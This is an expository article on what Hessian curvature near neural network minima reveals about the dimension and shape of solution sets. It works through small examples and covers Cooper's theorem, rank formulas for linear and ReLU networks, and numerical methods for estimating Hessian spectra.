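# What Hessian curvature near minima shows about the set of neural network solutions

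## Loss surfaces, Hessians and solution sets

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples, and the training loss measures how far off the outputs still are. The loss surface is the training loss as a function of all the weights, with the loss as the surface's height at each setting of the weights. For a network with a million weights, this surface lies over a million-dimensional space and cannot be drawn, so researchers study it through local measurements. The most common of these is slope, followed by curvature.

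At the end of training, the loss surface curves sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, traces this pattern across many architectures and datasets. Researchers have drawn broad conclusions from it about the whole set of weight settings that fit the data. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, suggested that good solutions form large connected regions, and thought that so much flatness made the older picture of isolated basins misleading. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, went further. They moved a trained network along its flat directions and reported networks with nearly the same outputs but very different internal workings. Drawing such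 broad conclusions from curvature measurements takes several steps, each of which can fail separately.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

Write θ for the list of all n weights and f(θ, x) for the network's output on input x. With N training examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, the training loss is the average penalty

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is never negative and grows with the error. A minimum is a weight setting with no lower loss nearby, and a global minimum has no lower loss anywhere. The solution set, at a threshold ε that the researcher picks, contains every θ with L(θ) ≤ ε. At ε = 0 (for a loss such as squared error, which reaches zero when output and target agree) only the exact fits remain, and fitting every training target exactly goes by the name of interpolation. The low-loss region of a trained network is the connected part of the solution set around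 it.

The gradient g is the list of the n first derivatives of L, one per weight. It points uphill, and gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly replaces θ by θ − ηg, where η is a small number called the learning rate. The Hessian H is the n × n matrix of second derivatives. Together they describe how the loss changes under a small change of weights δ:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

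At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the last term remains. An eigenvector of H is a direction v that the matrix only scales, Hv = λv, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. A step of length s along a unit eigenvector raises the loss by about ½λs². Because H is symmetric, it has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the change in loss from any small step is about the sum of the changes from its components along them.

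The set of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. In trained networks, it usually consists of a few large eigenvalues, called the outliers, and many near zero, called the bulk. The surface curves downwards in directions with negative eigenvalues, and a point with zero gradient and curvature of both signs is a saddle point. A direction is flat if its curvature is zero or below a stated threshold. The directions with exactly zero curvature span the null space, and those below a threshold greater than zero span an approximate null space. These definitions are based on the second-order formula, which ignores terms in δ of third order and higher.

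### A network with two weights

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, and no non-linearity between them. With weights a and b its output is abx. Give it a single training example, input 1 and target 1, and the usual squared error:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, and Yang (2021), in *The Landscape of Multi-Layer Linear Neural Network*, both use products of this kind because the calculations can be done by hand. The gradient, ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a), is zero at the origin, a saddle point with loss ½, and wherever ab = 1. The exact fits therefore form a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative.

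The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 off the diagonal. On the hyperbola, the off-diagonal entries equal 1, the determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, and the trace is a² + b², so the eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. Their eigenvectors are (b, a) and (a, −b), respectively. The second is tangent to the curve, because the point (t, 1/t) moves in the direction (1, −1/t²) as t grows, which is a multiple of (a, −b). Here the null space coincides with the tangent space, the directions in which one can start to move while staying in the solution set.

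From (1, 1), a step of 0.1 × (1, 1) leads to (1.1, 1.1) and a loss of about 0.022. A step of the same length along the flat direction leads to (1.1, 0.9) and a loss of 0.00005. This loss is small but not zero because the step is straight and the hyperbola bends away from it. In general, a step s(a, −b) gives a loss of ½s⁴, a fourth-order term that the second-order formula does not include.

With the error written as r = ab − 1, the Hessian is the sum of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is built from the first derivatives of the output, and r times the matrix of the output's second derivatives. On the hyperbola, r = 0, so only the Gauss–Newton matrix remains. A single training example contributes a single gradient, (b, a), so one of this matrix's two eigenvalues is zero. Yang shows that for longer chains of single units, the solutions form a surface with one dimension fewer than the number of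 weights, and on that surface the Hessian has just one non-zero eigenvalue.

Curvature also varies along the curve. The steep eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), and Gan notes that it has no upper limit. Yet both settings give the same network, which returns its input, because multiplying a by any nonzero number t and dividing b by t leaves the product unchanged. A continuous weight change like this, which doesn't alter the network's function, is called a symmetry direction.

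### Sparse and structured

People call a solution set sparse, or structured, and mean quite different things by it. The hyperbola separates some of them.

| Claim about the solution set | Meaning | The curve ab = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated points | Each solution has a neighbourhood with no other solution in it | False: every solution has others arbitrarily close |
| Low volume | Solutions fill a tiny share of weight space | True: a curve has zero area |
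| Few mechanisms | The solutions compute their answers in only a few different ways | True: all of them return the input, by two multiplications |
| A surface | Solutions join up into a continuous shape | True: one-dimensional |
| Connected clusters | The set falls into separate connected pieces | True: two branches |
| Symmetry copies | One solution yields many others that compute the same function | True: rescaling and a joint change of sign produce all of them from (1, 1) |

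So a set can have zero area even though none of its points is isolated. With a looser threshold, the area is no longer zero. Within the square where both weights lie between −2 and 2, the set covers about 3.5% of the area at ε = 0.005 and about 0.35% at ε = 0.00005. Any statement about volume must therefore specify a threshold and a region.

A solution set can also have low volume without being a thin curve. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, reviews the perceptron, a one-layer network that classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum. With weights confined to a sphere, each training example rules out half of the sphere, and what remains is convex, a single piece without dents. But a random weight setting gets each random example right with probability one half, so 100 examples leave on average 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the sphere, less than one part in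 10³⁰. If the weights can only be +1 or −1, the solutions are scattered corners of a cube, and how isolated a solution is depends on how it was chosen. *Typical* solutions of this binary perceptron are completely isolated, according to *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023), while the solutions that algorithms reach usually lie in dense clusters. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, connect these rare clusters to the success of learning algorithms. A loss defined only on binary weights has no Hessian, so the result bears more on how solution sets are described than on any curvature measurement, but it is a reason not to treat the solutions training finds as random draws from the set.

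Whether a solution is isolated also depends on which solutions are counted. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) sorts solutions by margin, the amount by which the weighted sum clears the decision boundary. In the dense regions, solutions of equal margin are isolated from one another but connect through solutions of smaller margin.

Volume can also be measured locally. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define solution density as the probability that adding random Gaussian noise to a pretrained model's weights improves its score on a task by at least a given margin. Among Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, density rose with size. Most of the improved models were better at one task and worse at others. This set of solutions differs from the one defined by training loss, and it can be dense around one pretrained model while filling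 a negligible share of weight space overall.

### Why the shape of the set matters

The oldest reason for interest in curvature at minima comes from optimisation. In the classical analysis, gradient descent with learning rate η settles at a minimum only if the largest Hessian eigenvalue there stays below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, so on the hyperbola training can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), although both fit perfectly. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) reports an experiment that minimises ½(1 − xyzw)² from a dense grid of starting points at a learning rate of 0.2, for which the limit is 10. Across a whole region of starting points, every run ended at a minimum whose largest eigenvalue fell in the narrow range between 9.9 and 10.

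Model merging, in its simplest form, averages the weights of two trained networks, which works only if the average is also a good solution. The settings (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit exactly and lie on the same branch, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of about 0.16. Two separately trained networks show mode connectivity when a low-loss path joins them. The path may be curved, as it is here.

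Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers. If the network's low-loss region contains other networks that do the same task in different ways, an explanation of the first network describes one training run and may not describe what the task requires. Huang and colleagues present their method as a way to distinguish what is specific to a training run from what the task requires.

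### From a spectrum to a solution set

The full inference from a trained network with many near-zero Hessian eigenvalues to a large, connected and varied set of solutions needs six premises.

1. The point is near a minimum. At (1.1, 1), just off the hyperbola, the loss is only 0.005, but the gradient is not zero and the eigenvalues are about 2.31 and −0.10, so the exactly flat direction has gone. Sagun and colleagues found small negative eigenvalues and small but non-zero gradients in real networks even after long training. Huang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by measuring a different loss, the squared distance between a network's outputs and those of the trained network, which is zero at the trained network by construction. The price is a narrower set: networks that imitate this one on a chosen batch of inputs, rather than all networks that do the task.

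2. The measured spectrum is accurate. The Hessian of a network with 22 million weights, the size of the image classifier that Huang and colleagues studied, has nearly 5 × 10¹⁴ entries. Nobody stores it, and researchers compute selected eigenvalues or estimate the rest. They must also decide what counts as flat; Huang and colleagues set the cut-off between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ of the largest eigenvalue, depending on the experiment.

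3. Flat directions are real directions of the solution set. Moving along a smooth curve of exact fits keeps the loss constant, so the curve's direction must have zero curvature. The reverse can fail: the function w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0 and no other minimum. *Ill-Posedness and Optimization Geometry for Nonlinear Neural Network Training* (2020) nevertheless goes straight from one zero eigenvalue to a continuous surface of global minima. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, and Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, reach such surfaces by another route, from the surplus of weights over training constraints.

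4. Flat directions lead to different networks. On the hyperbola they never do. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "false flatness" for flatness that comes only from symmetry, and keeps "intrinsic flatness" for low curvature that survives once one has factored the symmetry directions out. Even then "different" needs a definition, since two networks may differ in their answers to new inputs, in their internal workings, or in both.

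5. The local picture extends to the whole set. Nothing in the Hessian at (1, 1) betrays the second branch through (−1, −1). For every threshold below ½ the two branches lie in separate pieces, and at ½ the pieces meet at the origin. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a local search and leaves open whether other basins exist.

6. The model and the directions under study are representative. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the random search of Gan and Isola on 18 models, with 300 perturbations each, and checks the best 20 on held-out questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it finds improved versions of 12 models and none for the other six. For the three behaviours whose regions in weight space were narrowest, the search fails in every model. Someone who had tried a single model, or a single behaviour, could have come away with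 either answer.

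## What zero curvature says about dimension

On the hyperbola ab = 1, the Hessian has one zero eigenvalue at every point, and the curve is one-dimensional. The number of zero eigenvalues matches the dimension of the solution set only under certain conditions, which follow from how the network's outputs enter the Hessian. When those conditions hold, researchers could find the dimension by training one network and counting its zero eigenvalues.

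### The two parts of the Hessian

A network with K outputs and N training examples has to match NK numbers. Call this total d, let fⱼ(θ) be the output that should equal the j-th target yⱼ, and let rⱼ = fⱼ − yⱼ be the error, or residual. Take the squared loss L = ½ Σ rⱼ². (Leaving out the factor 1/N rescales the eigenvalues but changes none of the zeros.) Its gradient is Σ rⱼ∇fⱼ, and differentiating once more with the product rule gives

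H = Σ ∇fⱼ∇fⱼᵀ + Σ rⱼ∇²fⱼ.

The output gradients form the rows of a d × n matrix J, the Jacobian. The first sum is then JᵀJ, the Gauss–Newton matrix. The other sum, the residual term, contains the second derivatives of each output, multiplied by that output's error. At an exact fit all errors are zero, so H = JᵀJ. The curvature along a direction v is then vᵀJᵀJv, the squared length of Jv, so v is flat exactly when Jv = 0, which means that no training output changes to first order along v. The rank of the Hessian, its number of non-zero eigenvalues, therefore equals the number of linearly independent output gradients.

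When the fit is not exact, the residual term also affects the Hessian's eigenvalues. At the point (1.1, 1), the Gauss–Newton matrix of the two-weight network has eigenvalues 2.21 and 0, and the residual term has eigenvalues ±0.1. Their sum has the eigenvalues 2.31 and −0.10 found earlier. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019) prove in *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training* that the product of the two matrices tends to zero as the layers get wider, so the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues are approximately those of one matrix together with those of the other. The residual term vanishes as training approaches a global minimum.

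The residual term can also vanish without an exact fit. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) points out that this happens if the output is linear in the weights, because the output's second derivatives are then zero. For noisy labels, Arjevani's condition is that the loss's derivative with respect to the output averages to zero for each input. For example, if half the labels for an input are 0 and half are 1, and the network outputs ½, the errors of +½ and −½ multiply the same second derivative and cancel.

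Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that compares predicted probabilities with the correct class. With definite labels, this loss approaches zero only as the network's raw scores grow without limit, so the residual term never fully disappears. The number of constraints also changes. According to *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026), the second-derivative matrix of this loss with respect to K scores has rank at most K − 1. Adding the same number to all K scores doesn't change the probabilities, so each example contributes at most K − 1 constraints.

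### Cooper's theorem

Each target imposes one equation on the weights, and each equation normally removes one dimension from the set of exact fits. Cooper proved a precise version of this rule for networks with n weights, smooth outputs and d < n scalar targets. After at most an arbitrarily small change to the targets, the exact fits either do not exist or form a smooth manifold of dimension n − d, a curved surface with no corners or crossings. With a million weights and 50,000 targets, this manifold would have 950,000 dimensions. If the surfaces defined by the equations fⱼ = yⱼ meet transversally, the Hessian at every exact fit has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues.

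Surfaces meet transversally when the output gradients, which are perpendicular to them, are linearly independent. For example, two planes meet transversally if they cross along a line, but not if they coincide. When the gradients are independent, the Jacobian has full rank d, so one can solve the equations locally for d of the weights in terms of the other n − d.

Adding a second hidden unit and an output bias to the two-weight network gives it five weights and the output (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x + c. Suppose it is trained on two examples, input 0 with target 0 and input 1 with target 1. The exact fits satisfy c = 0 and a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1, so they form a set of 5 − 2 = 3 dimensions. At the solution where a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other weights are zero, the two output gradients, in the order (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, c), are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0, 1). The Hessian's eigenvalues there are 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41, 2 −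 √2 ≈ 0.59 and three zeros. One flat direction raises a₁ and lowers b₁ by the same amount, and the other two change a₂ alone and b₂ alone.

A third example, with input 2 and target 2, lies on the same straight line as the first two, so every network that fits those two also fits the third. The solution set keeps its three dimensions instead of dropping to 5 − 3 = 2. The new gradient, (2, 2, 0, 0, 1), is twice the second minus the first, so the surfaces do not meet transversally. The theorem avoids such coincidences by changing the targets slightly, but here even a tiny change can eliminate every exact fit. If the third target moves to 2.01, no straight line passes through all three points.

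The small change comes from Sard's theorem, a general result about smooth functions. It implies that the lists of targets for which the gradients become dependent at some exact fit have zero volume among all possible lists, so "generically" refers to the data. In the two-weight example, a target of 0 gives the equation ab = 0, whose solutions are two lines that cross at the origin. If the target is 0.001, the solutions form a smooth hyperbola. Real data are not random lists of numbers, though, and a conclusion that holds for almost all data sets can fail for the one a researcher has.

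The theorem's smoothness requirement excludes networks built from ReLU units, which have a corner at zero because they output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. Cooper uses a smoothed version. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) suggests that its own bounds could be extended to smooth activations with help from Cooper's theorem (published in a journal as Cooper (2021), *Global Minima of Overparameterized Neural Networks*).

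The choice of loss affects the eigenvalues but not the surface of exact fits. Summing absolute errors or fourth powers of errors gives the same exact fits as summing squares. But with fourth powers, every second derivative of the loss is zero at an exact fit, so all n eigenvalues are zero even though the surface has n − d dimensions. Something similar happens under squared loss if an output's gradient is zero at the solution. An output w³ with target 0 has the smooth solution set w = 0, but its squared error, w⁶, has no curvature there. The eigenvalue count therefore requires non-zero output gradients as well as smooth solution surfaces. The proof uses the gradient condition without stating it.

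None of this guarantees that an exact fit exists. Cooper proves that one does when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. The proof projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide and places one unit's threshold just before each of them. The output weights are then found by solving a triangular system of equations. *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (Constantinescu and Popescu, 2024) extends the existence result to any locally integrable activation function that is not a straight line. These widths are sufficient but not necessary, and they are large. For 50,000 examples, one layer would have 50,000 units.

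Networks with layers this wide have flat directions even at points that are not solutions. If the last hidden layer has m units and m is larger than the number of examples N, each output has m + 1 incoming weights, including its bias, and only N examples constrain them. That leaves at least m + 1 − N directions per output along which the weights can move any distance without changing the training outputs. Cooper (2020), in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, uses this to show that the Hessian of such a network has some zero eigenvalues at every point with zero gradient, whatever the loss there. The paper also describes a more extreme case in networks of any width with four or more layers. When all the weights in certain layers are zero, the network gives the same output for every input, and the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and zeros everywhere else. Counting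 zero eigenvalues alone would wrongly suggest that these points lie on a very high-dimensional set of solutions.

The gradient of the squared loss is Jᵀr, so any stationary point where the rows of J are linearly independent has r = 0 and fits the data exactly. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves under stated assumptions that, for weights outside an exceptional set, the rows are independent for almost every choice of training inputs. The proof fixes the weights before varying the inputs, but trained weights depend on the inputs, so the result does not guarantee that the rows are independent at the end of training.

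### Tangent directions and flat directions

Directions tangent to the solution set are always flat. Along a smooth curve θ(t) of exact fits, the second derivative of the loss in t is zero:

θ′ᵀHθ′ + ∇Lᵀθ″ = 0.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so θ′ᵀHθ′ = 0. Since the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues there, Hθ′ must also be zero. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore an upper limit on the dimension of a smooth solution set. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) checks this by hand for networks whose units square their inputs. It derives two families of tangent directions, shows that both lie in the Hessian's null space, and confirms that their dimensions add up to the dimension of the solution manifold.

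The converse, that flat directions are tangent, needs a condition on the Jacobian's rank. At an exact fit where the Jacobian has full rank, the tangent space equals the null space, as *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) states in a lemma. The converse also holds when the rank is lower than d, as long as the rank is the same at all nearby weights. In the five-weight network with three examples, the Jacobian has rank 2 at all weights near the solution, and all three flat directions are tangent to the three-dimensional solution set.

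If the rank drops only at the solution itself, the count can be badly wrong. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, describes a case with three weights and two inputs, where the weights that give a fixed output form spheres around (−1, 0, 0) for one input and (1, 0, 0) for the other. If both spheres have radius 1, they touch only at the origin, the only solution. Both gradients there lie along the first axis, and near the origin the loss is approximately 4x² + (y² + z²)². The Hessian's eigenvalues are 8, 0 and 0. Two zero eigenvalues suggest a surface, and subtracting the number of constraints from the number of weights suggests a curve, but the solution set is a single point. The Hessian at the origin cannot distinguish this case from one where the solutions form a two-dimensional surface.

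### Exact counts in linear and ReLU networks

Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices, violate Cooper's assumptions, but the dimension of their set of minima can still be calculated. Their outputs depend on the weights only through the product of the matrices. If the narrowest layer, counting input and output, has q units, this product has rank at most q. The K × d₀ matrices of rank q form a set of dimension q(d₀ + K − q), and moving along the remaining dimensions of weight space leaves the product unchanged. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024) prove in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* that the minima form a smooth manifold of dimension n − q(d₀ + K − q). They assume that the inputs span all d₀ dimensions and that the singular values of the best-fitting matrix are positive and distinct. For the two-weight network, the manifold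 has dimension 2 − 1 = 1.

They also state that the Hessian has this many zero eigenvalues. In the proof, they drop the residual term because the gradient is zero, which is justified only if no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. With such a bottleneck, the product cannot reach the best-fitting matrix, and some error remains. The count still holds in simple cases, such as approximating the 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal by a column times a row. At the balanced minimum, the Gauss–Newton matrix has eigenvalues 4, 2, 2 and 0. Adding the residual term changes these to 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the Hessian has one zero eigenvalue, as the formula predicts.

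Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, give rank formulas that also apply during training. Let r be the number of dimensions the inputs span, and q the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. If every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape permits, the Gauss–Newton matrix has rank exactly q(r + K − q). For the full Hessian at the start of training, they prove an upper bound, and in their experiments the rank equals 2qM − Lq² + q(r + K), where M is the total number of hidden units and L the number of weight matrices. The experiments computed full Hessians at 64-bit precision on small versions of three standard image data sets.

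A large null space doesn't require more weights than targets. A linear network of about the size in these experiments, with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, and 10 outputs, has 2,720 weights. The formulas give a Hessian of rank 1,440 at the start and a Gauss–Newton matrix of rank 640. The residual term fades during training, so the Hessian ends with 640 non-zero eigenvalues and 2,080 zeros. Once the examples span all 64 input dimensions, adding more doesn't change these numbers. With 1,000 images there are 10,000 targets, nearly four times as many as weights, and n − d is negative. The minima still form a surface of 2,080 dimensions, because most of the constraints are redundant.

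Exact zeros are much harder to prove once units are non-linear. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Singh and colleagues show, under mild assumptions, that the Hessian's rank at convergence is at most M(r + K − 1), where M now counts the units that are active on some input. This guarantees one zero eigenvalue per active unit, the same number that follows from the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units alone. A network with 64 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 7,400 weights, and the bound guarantees 100 zero eigenvalues.

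The measured spectra look much flatter than this guarantee. In networks with tanh units, a smooth S-shaped activation, Singh and colleagues found many eigenvalues that were tiny but nonzero. Counting every eigenvalue above machine precision gave an inflated rank, while counting only those above a reasonable threshold came close to the formula for linear networks. They had no proof for non-linear networks, and they studied only fully connected networks. The thresholded count is useful for compressing the Hessian, but the formula for the dimension of the solution set needs the exact rank.

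MacKay's effective dimension avoids a sharp threshold by summing λ/(λ + ε) over all eigenvalues λ, so that eigenvalues far above ε count as nearly 1 and those far below it as nearly 0. At the five-weight solution with two examples and ε = 0.1, the effective dimension is about 1.83 and the rank is 2. The effective dimension never exceeds the rank, which is one reason *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) gives for using the Hessian's rank to measure a model's complexity. Both numbers describe how many directions the data constrain near one point.

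### Discarded information

In linear networks, output gradients become dependent because the outputs depend only on a product of matrices. Hebbar proposed that gradients can also become dependent because the network discards information that distinguishes its training inputs, which could happen in non-linear networks too.

If m training inputs produce identical activations at some layer, the network computes the same thing for each of them from that layer on. (It can fit them all only if they share a target.) Their output gradients therefore agree in every later weight and can differ only in the earlier ones. If there are p earlier weights, the m gradients span at most p + 1 dimensions. With 100 such inputs and 20 earlier weights, the gradients span at most 21 dimensions instead of 100, so the Hessian has at least 79 more zero eigenvalues than it would if the gradients were independent. ReLU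 units strengthen the effect because a unit that is off for an input blocks the gradient to the weights that feed it.

A larger null space allows a solution manifold of higher dimension but does not guarantee one, as Hebbar notes. He expected training to favour higher-dimensional manifolds, since they should attract gradient descent from a larger region of weight space. He therefore also expected it to favour networks that discard information. His early experiments gave this little support. In networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, the dimension of the manifold was a poor predictor of which solution training found. With more surplus weights, training became less likely to reach a solution with dependent gradients. Hebbar guessed that this was because less flat solutions had become more numerous.

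A commenter on Hebbar's post, carboniferous_umbraculum, objected that the mathematics was too general to reveal much about deep learning. The central result is the submersion theorem, a standard consequence of the implicit function theorem that holds for any smooth function with a full-rank Jacobian. The commenter also suspected that "information loss" was little more than another name for the low rank it was meant to explain, since a function that loses the distinction between certain points is constant on them.

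The criticism is fair for most of the argument and for Cooper's dimension count, which would hold for any smooth model with enough parameters. The step from merged activations to dependent gradients is different because it relies on a network computing in layers. But it requires activations to coincide exactly. Suppose that two inputs almost merge and that their gradients, in the only two weights that matter, are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The Hessian's eigenvalues are then about 2 and 0.00005. Under the cut-offs Huang and colleagues used, the second direction would count as flat in some experiments but not in others. But the gradients are independent, so each input still removes a full dimension from the set of exact fits.

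Hebbar later came to much the same view. He no longer believed that the exact claim mattered for practical networks. He thought the claim could be salvaged by replacing low rank with something like a small determinant, but he doubted that this version would be valuable.

### More targets than weights

Large language models do not meet the conditions of Cooper's theorem. During training, they predict the next token, a word or part of a word, at every position in the training text. A model with a billion weights trained on a trillion tokens has a thousand positions to predict for every weight. When d is larger than n, Sard's theorem instead implies that the lists of outputs the model can produce have zero volume among all possible lists, so almost every list of targets has no exact fit. A more direct obstacle to an exact fit is that the same words can have different continuations in the text,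 and no model can predict all of them with certainty.

The theorem therefore cannot explain the near-zero eigenvalues of language models. With so many targets, the Jacobian could have rank n, and the Gauss–Newton matrix would then have no zero eigenvalues. The residual term also remains unless the model's probabilities match the true frequencies closely enough for the errors to cancel on average. Symmetries could still produce exact zeros, as could repeated constraints like those in linear networks. Nearly dependent gradients would produce small but nonzero eigenvalues.

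Researchers can restore an exact fit by changing the loss. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of output-matching loss as Huang and colleagues, on a chosen set of probe inputs. At the trained weights, the Hessian of this loss is JᵀJ up to a constant factor, and its rank is at most the number of probes times the number of outputs. In a network with a million weights, 100 probes with 10 outputs each leave at least 999,000 zero eigenvalues, whether or not the network has learned anything. If the output gradients are independent, these flat directions are tangent to a surface of networks that agree on the 100 probes. But the dimension of that surface depends on the researcher's choice of probes, and drops by one with each additional independent output.

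For the training loss itself, the size of the Hessian's null space is an open question. *HessFormer* (2025) estimates Hessian spectra for foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, and finds a huge concentration of eigenvalues around 10⁻⁶. Its method approximates the spectrum without computing individual eigenvalues, and limited numerical precision adds further error, so it cannot distinguish these values from zero. The paper leaves open whether the Hessian has low rank or only a very large number of nearly flat directions.

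## How Hessian spectra are measured and what they show

The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, so researchers multiply it by chosen vectors and work out the eigenvalues from the results. The largest eigenvalues are easy to find this way, but those near zero, which correspond to flat directions, are hard to find.

### Multiplying by a matrix nobody stores

For a fixed vector v, the product gᵀv is a scalar function of the weights, and its gradient is Hv. Automatic differentiation can compute Hv, and Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, estimates that this takes about as much computation as two gradients.

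Researchers can also estimate Hv by finite differences. They compute the gradient at w + εv and at w − εv, where w is the weight vector and ε is a small number, then subtract the second gradient from the first and divide by 2ε. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), with v = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1, the gradients are (0.1, 0.11) and (−0.1, −0.09). The result is (1, 1), the first column of the Hessian.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use finite differences because their models' weights are split across many processors. If the step size ε is too large, the result averages the curvature over a stretch of the surface. If it is too small, the two gradients are almost equal and rounding error swamps their difference. With 32-bit numbers, they put the best step between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² and the typical error in Hv near 10⁻⁵. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format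 common in large-scale training, the error rises to about 10⁻². The choice of step size alone can make outliers disappear from a spectrum. When they tried different steps on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, outliers appeared for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² they disappeared and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H and rescaling it to unit length each time. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along an eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the vector turns toward the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. At the five-weight solution with two examples, the non-zero eigenvalues are about 3.41 and 0.59. Five multiplications reduce the ratio of the 0.59 component to the 3.41 component to 0.015% of its initial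 value. If the smaller eigenvalue were only 10% below the larger, the same reduction would take 84 multiplications.

For language models, computing even the largest eigenvalue takes a lot of computation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, note that iterative methods can need hundreds of Hessian-vector products and may fail to converge, and that the fastest code for these models often doesn't support second derivatives. They instead measure how large the learning rate can be before the next training update raises the loss. For plain gradient descent, and to second order, 2 divided by this learning rate is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. The measurement takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and they applied it to OLMo-2 language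 models with up to 7 billion weights. But one can't tell from a single average how many directions are flat.

The trace, the sum of all eigenvalues, has the same limitation. Researchers estimate it by filling a vector z with random entries of +1 and −1 and computing zᵀHz, which equals the trace on average. For the Hessian at the point (1, 1), the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 4 and 0, which average to the correct trace, 2. But a Hessian whose only nonzero eigenvalue is 100 has the same trace as one with a million eigenvalues of 0.0001. Averaging the squared length of Hz gives the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which distinguishes these two cases (10,000 against 0.01). Neither average can distinguish a very small eigenvalue from zero.

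### Estimating the whole spectrum

The Lanczos method keeps the intermediate vectors that power iteration discards. It starts from a random unit vector, multiplies by H repeatedly, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After m steps, it has reduced H to an m × m matrix whose eigenvalues can be computed directly. These eigenvalues, known as Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of H. Each Ritz value has a weight, the squared first entry of the corresponding unit eigenvector of the small matrix, and the weights add up to one.

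As Podorozhny derives, a random unit vector has on average 1/n of its squared length along each of the n eigenvectors. The weight of a Ritz value therefore estimates the share of eigenvalues near it. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature averages these estimates over several random starting vectors to obtain the density of the spectrum.

At the point (1, 1) in the two-weight network, the starting vector (1, 0) gives Ritz values of 2 and 0 with weight ½ each, which matches the true spectrum exactly. The starting vector (1, 1) gives only the eigenvalue 2, and (1, −1) gives only the eigenvalue 0. Averaging these last two runs gives the correct weight of ½ for each eigenvalue.

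The number of steps determines how small an eigenvalue the method can resolve. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) give a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. By this rule, ten steps reach 1% of the largest eigenvalue, and the 1,200 steps they used reach less than a millionth. They found larger errors for the Hessian than for the Gauss–Newton matrix. They attribute this to the Hessian's negative eigenvalues, because the method has to find both ends of the spectrum before the middle, which roughly halves the effective number of steps.

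More steps also need more memory. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and the method produces duplicate "ghost" eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues found that accuracy dropped after about 100 steps unless they stored every vector and corrected each new one against all the others. For a model with 168 million weights, this took around 750 gigabytes of memory, spread over 16 processors.

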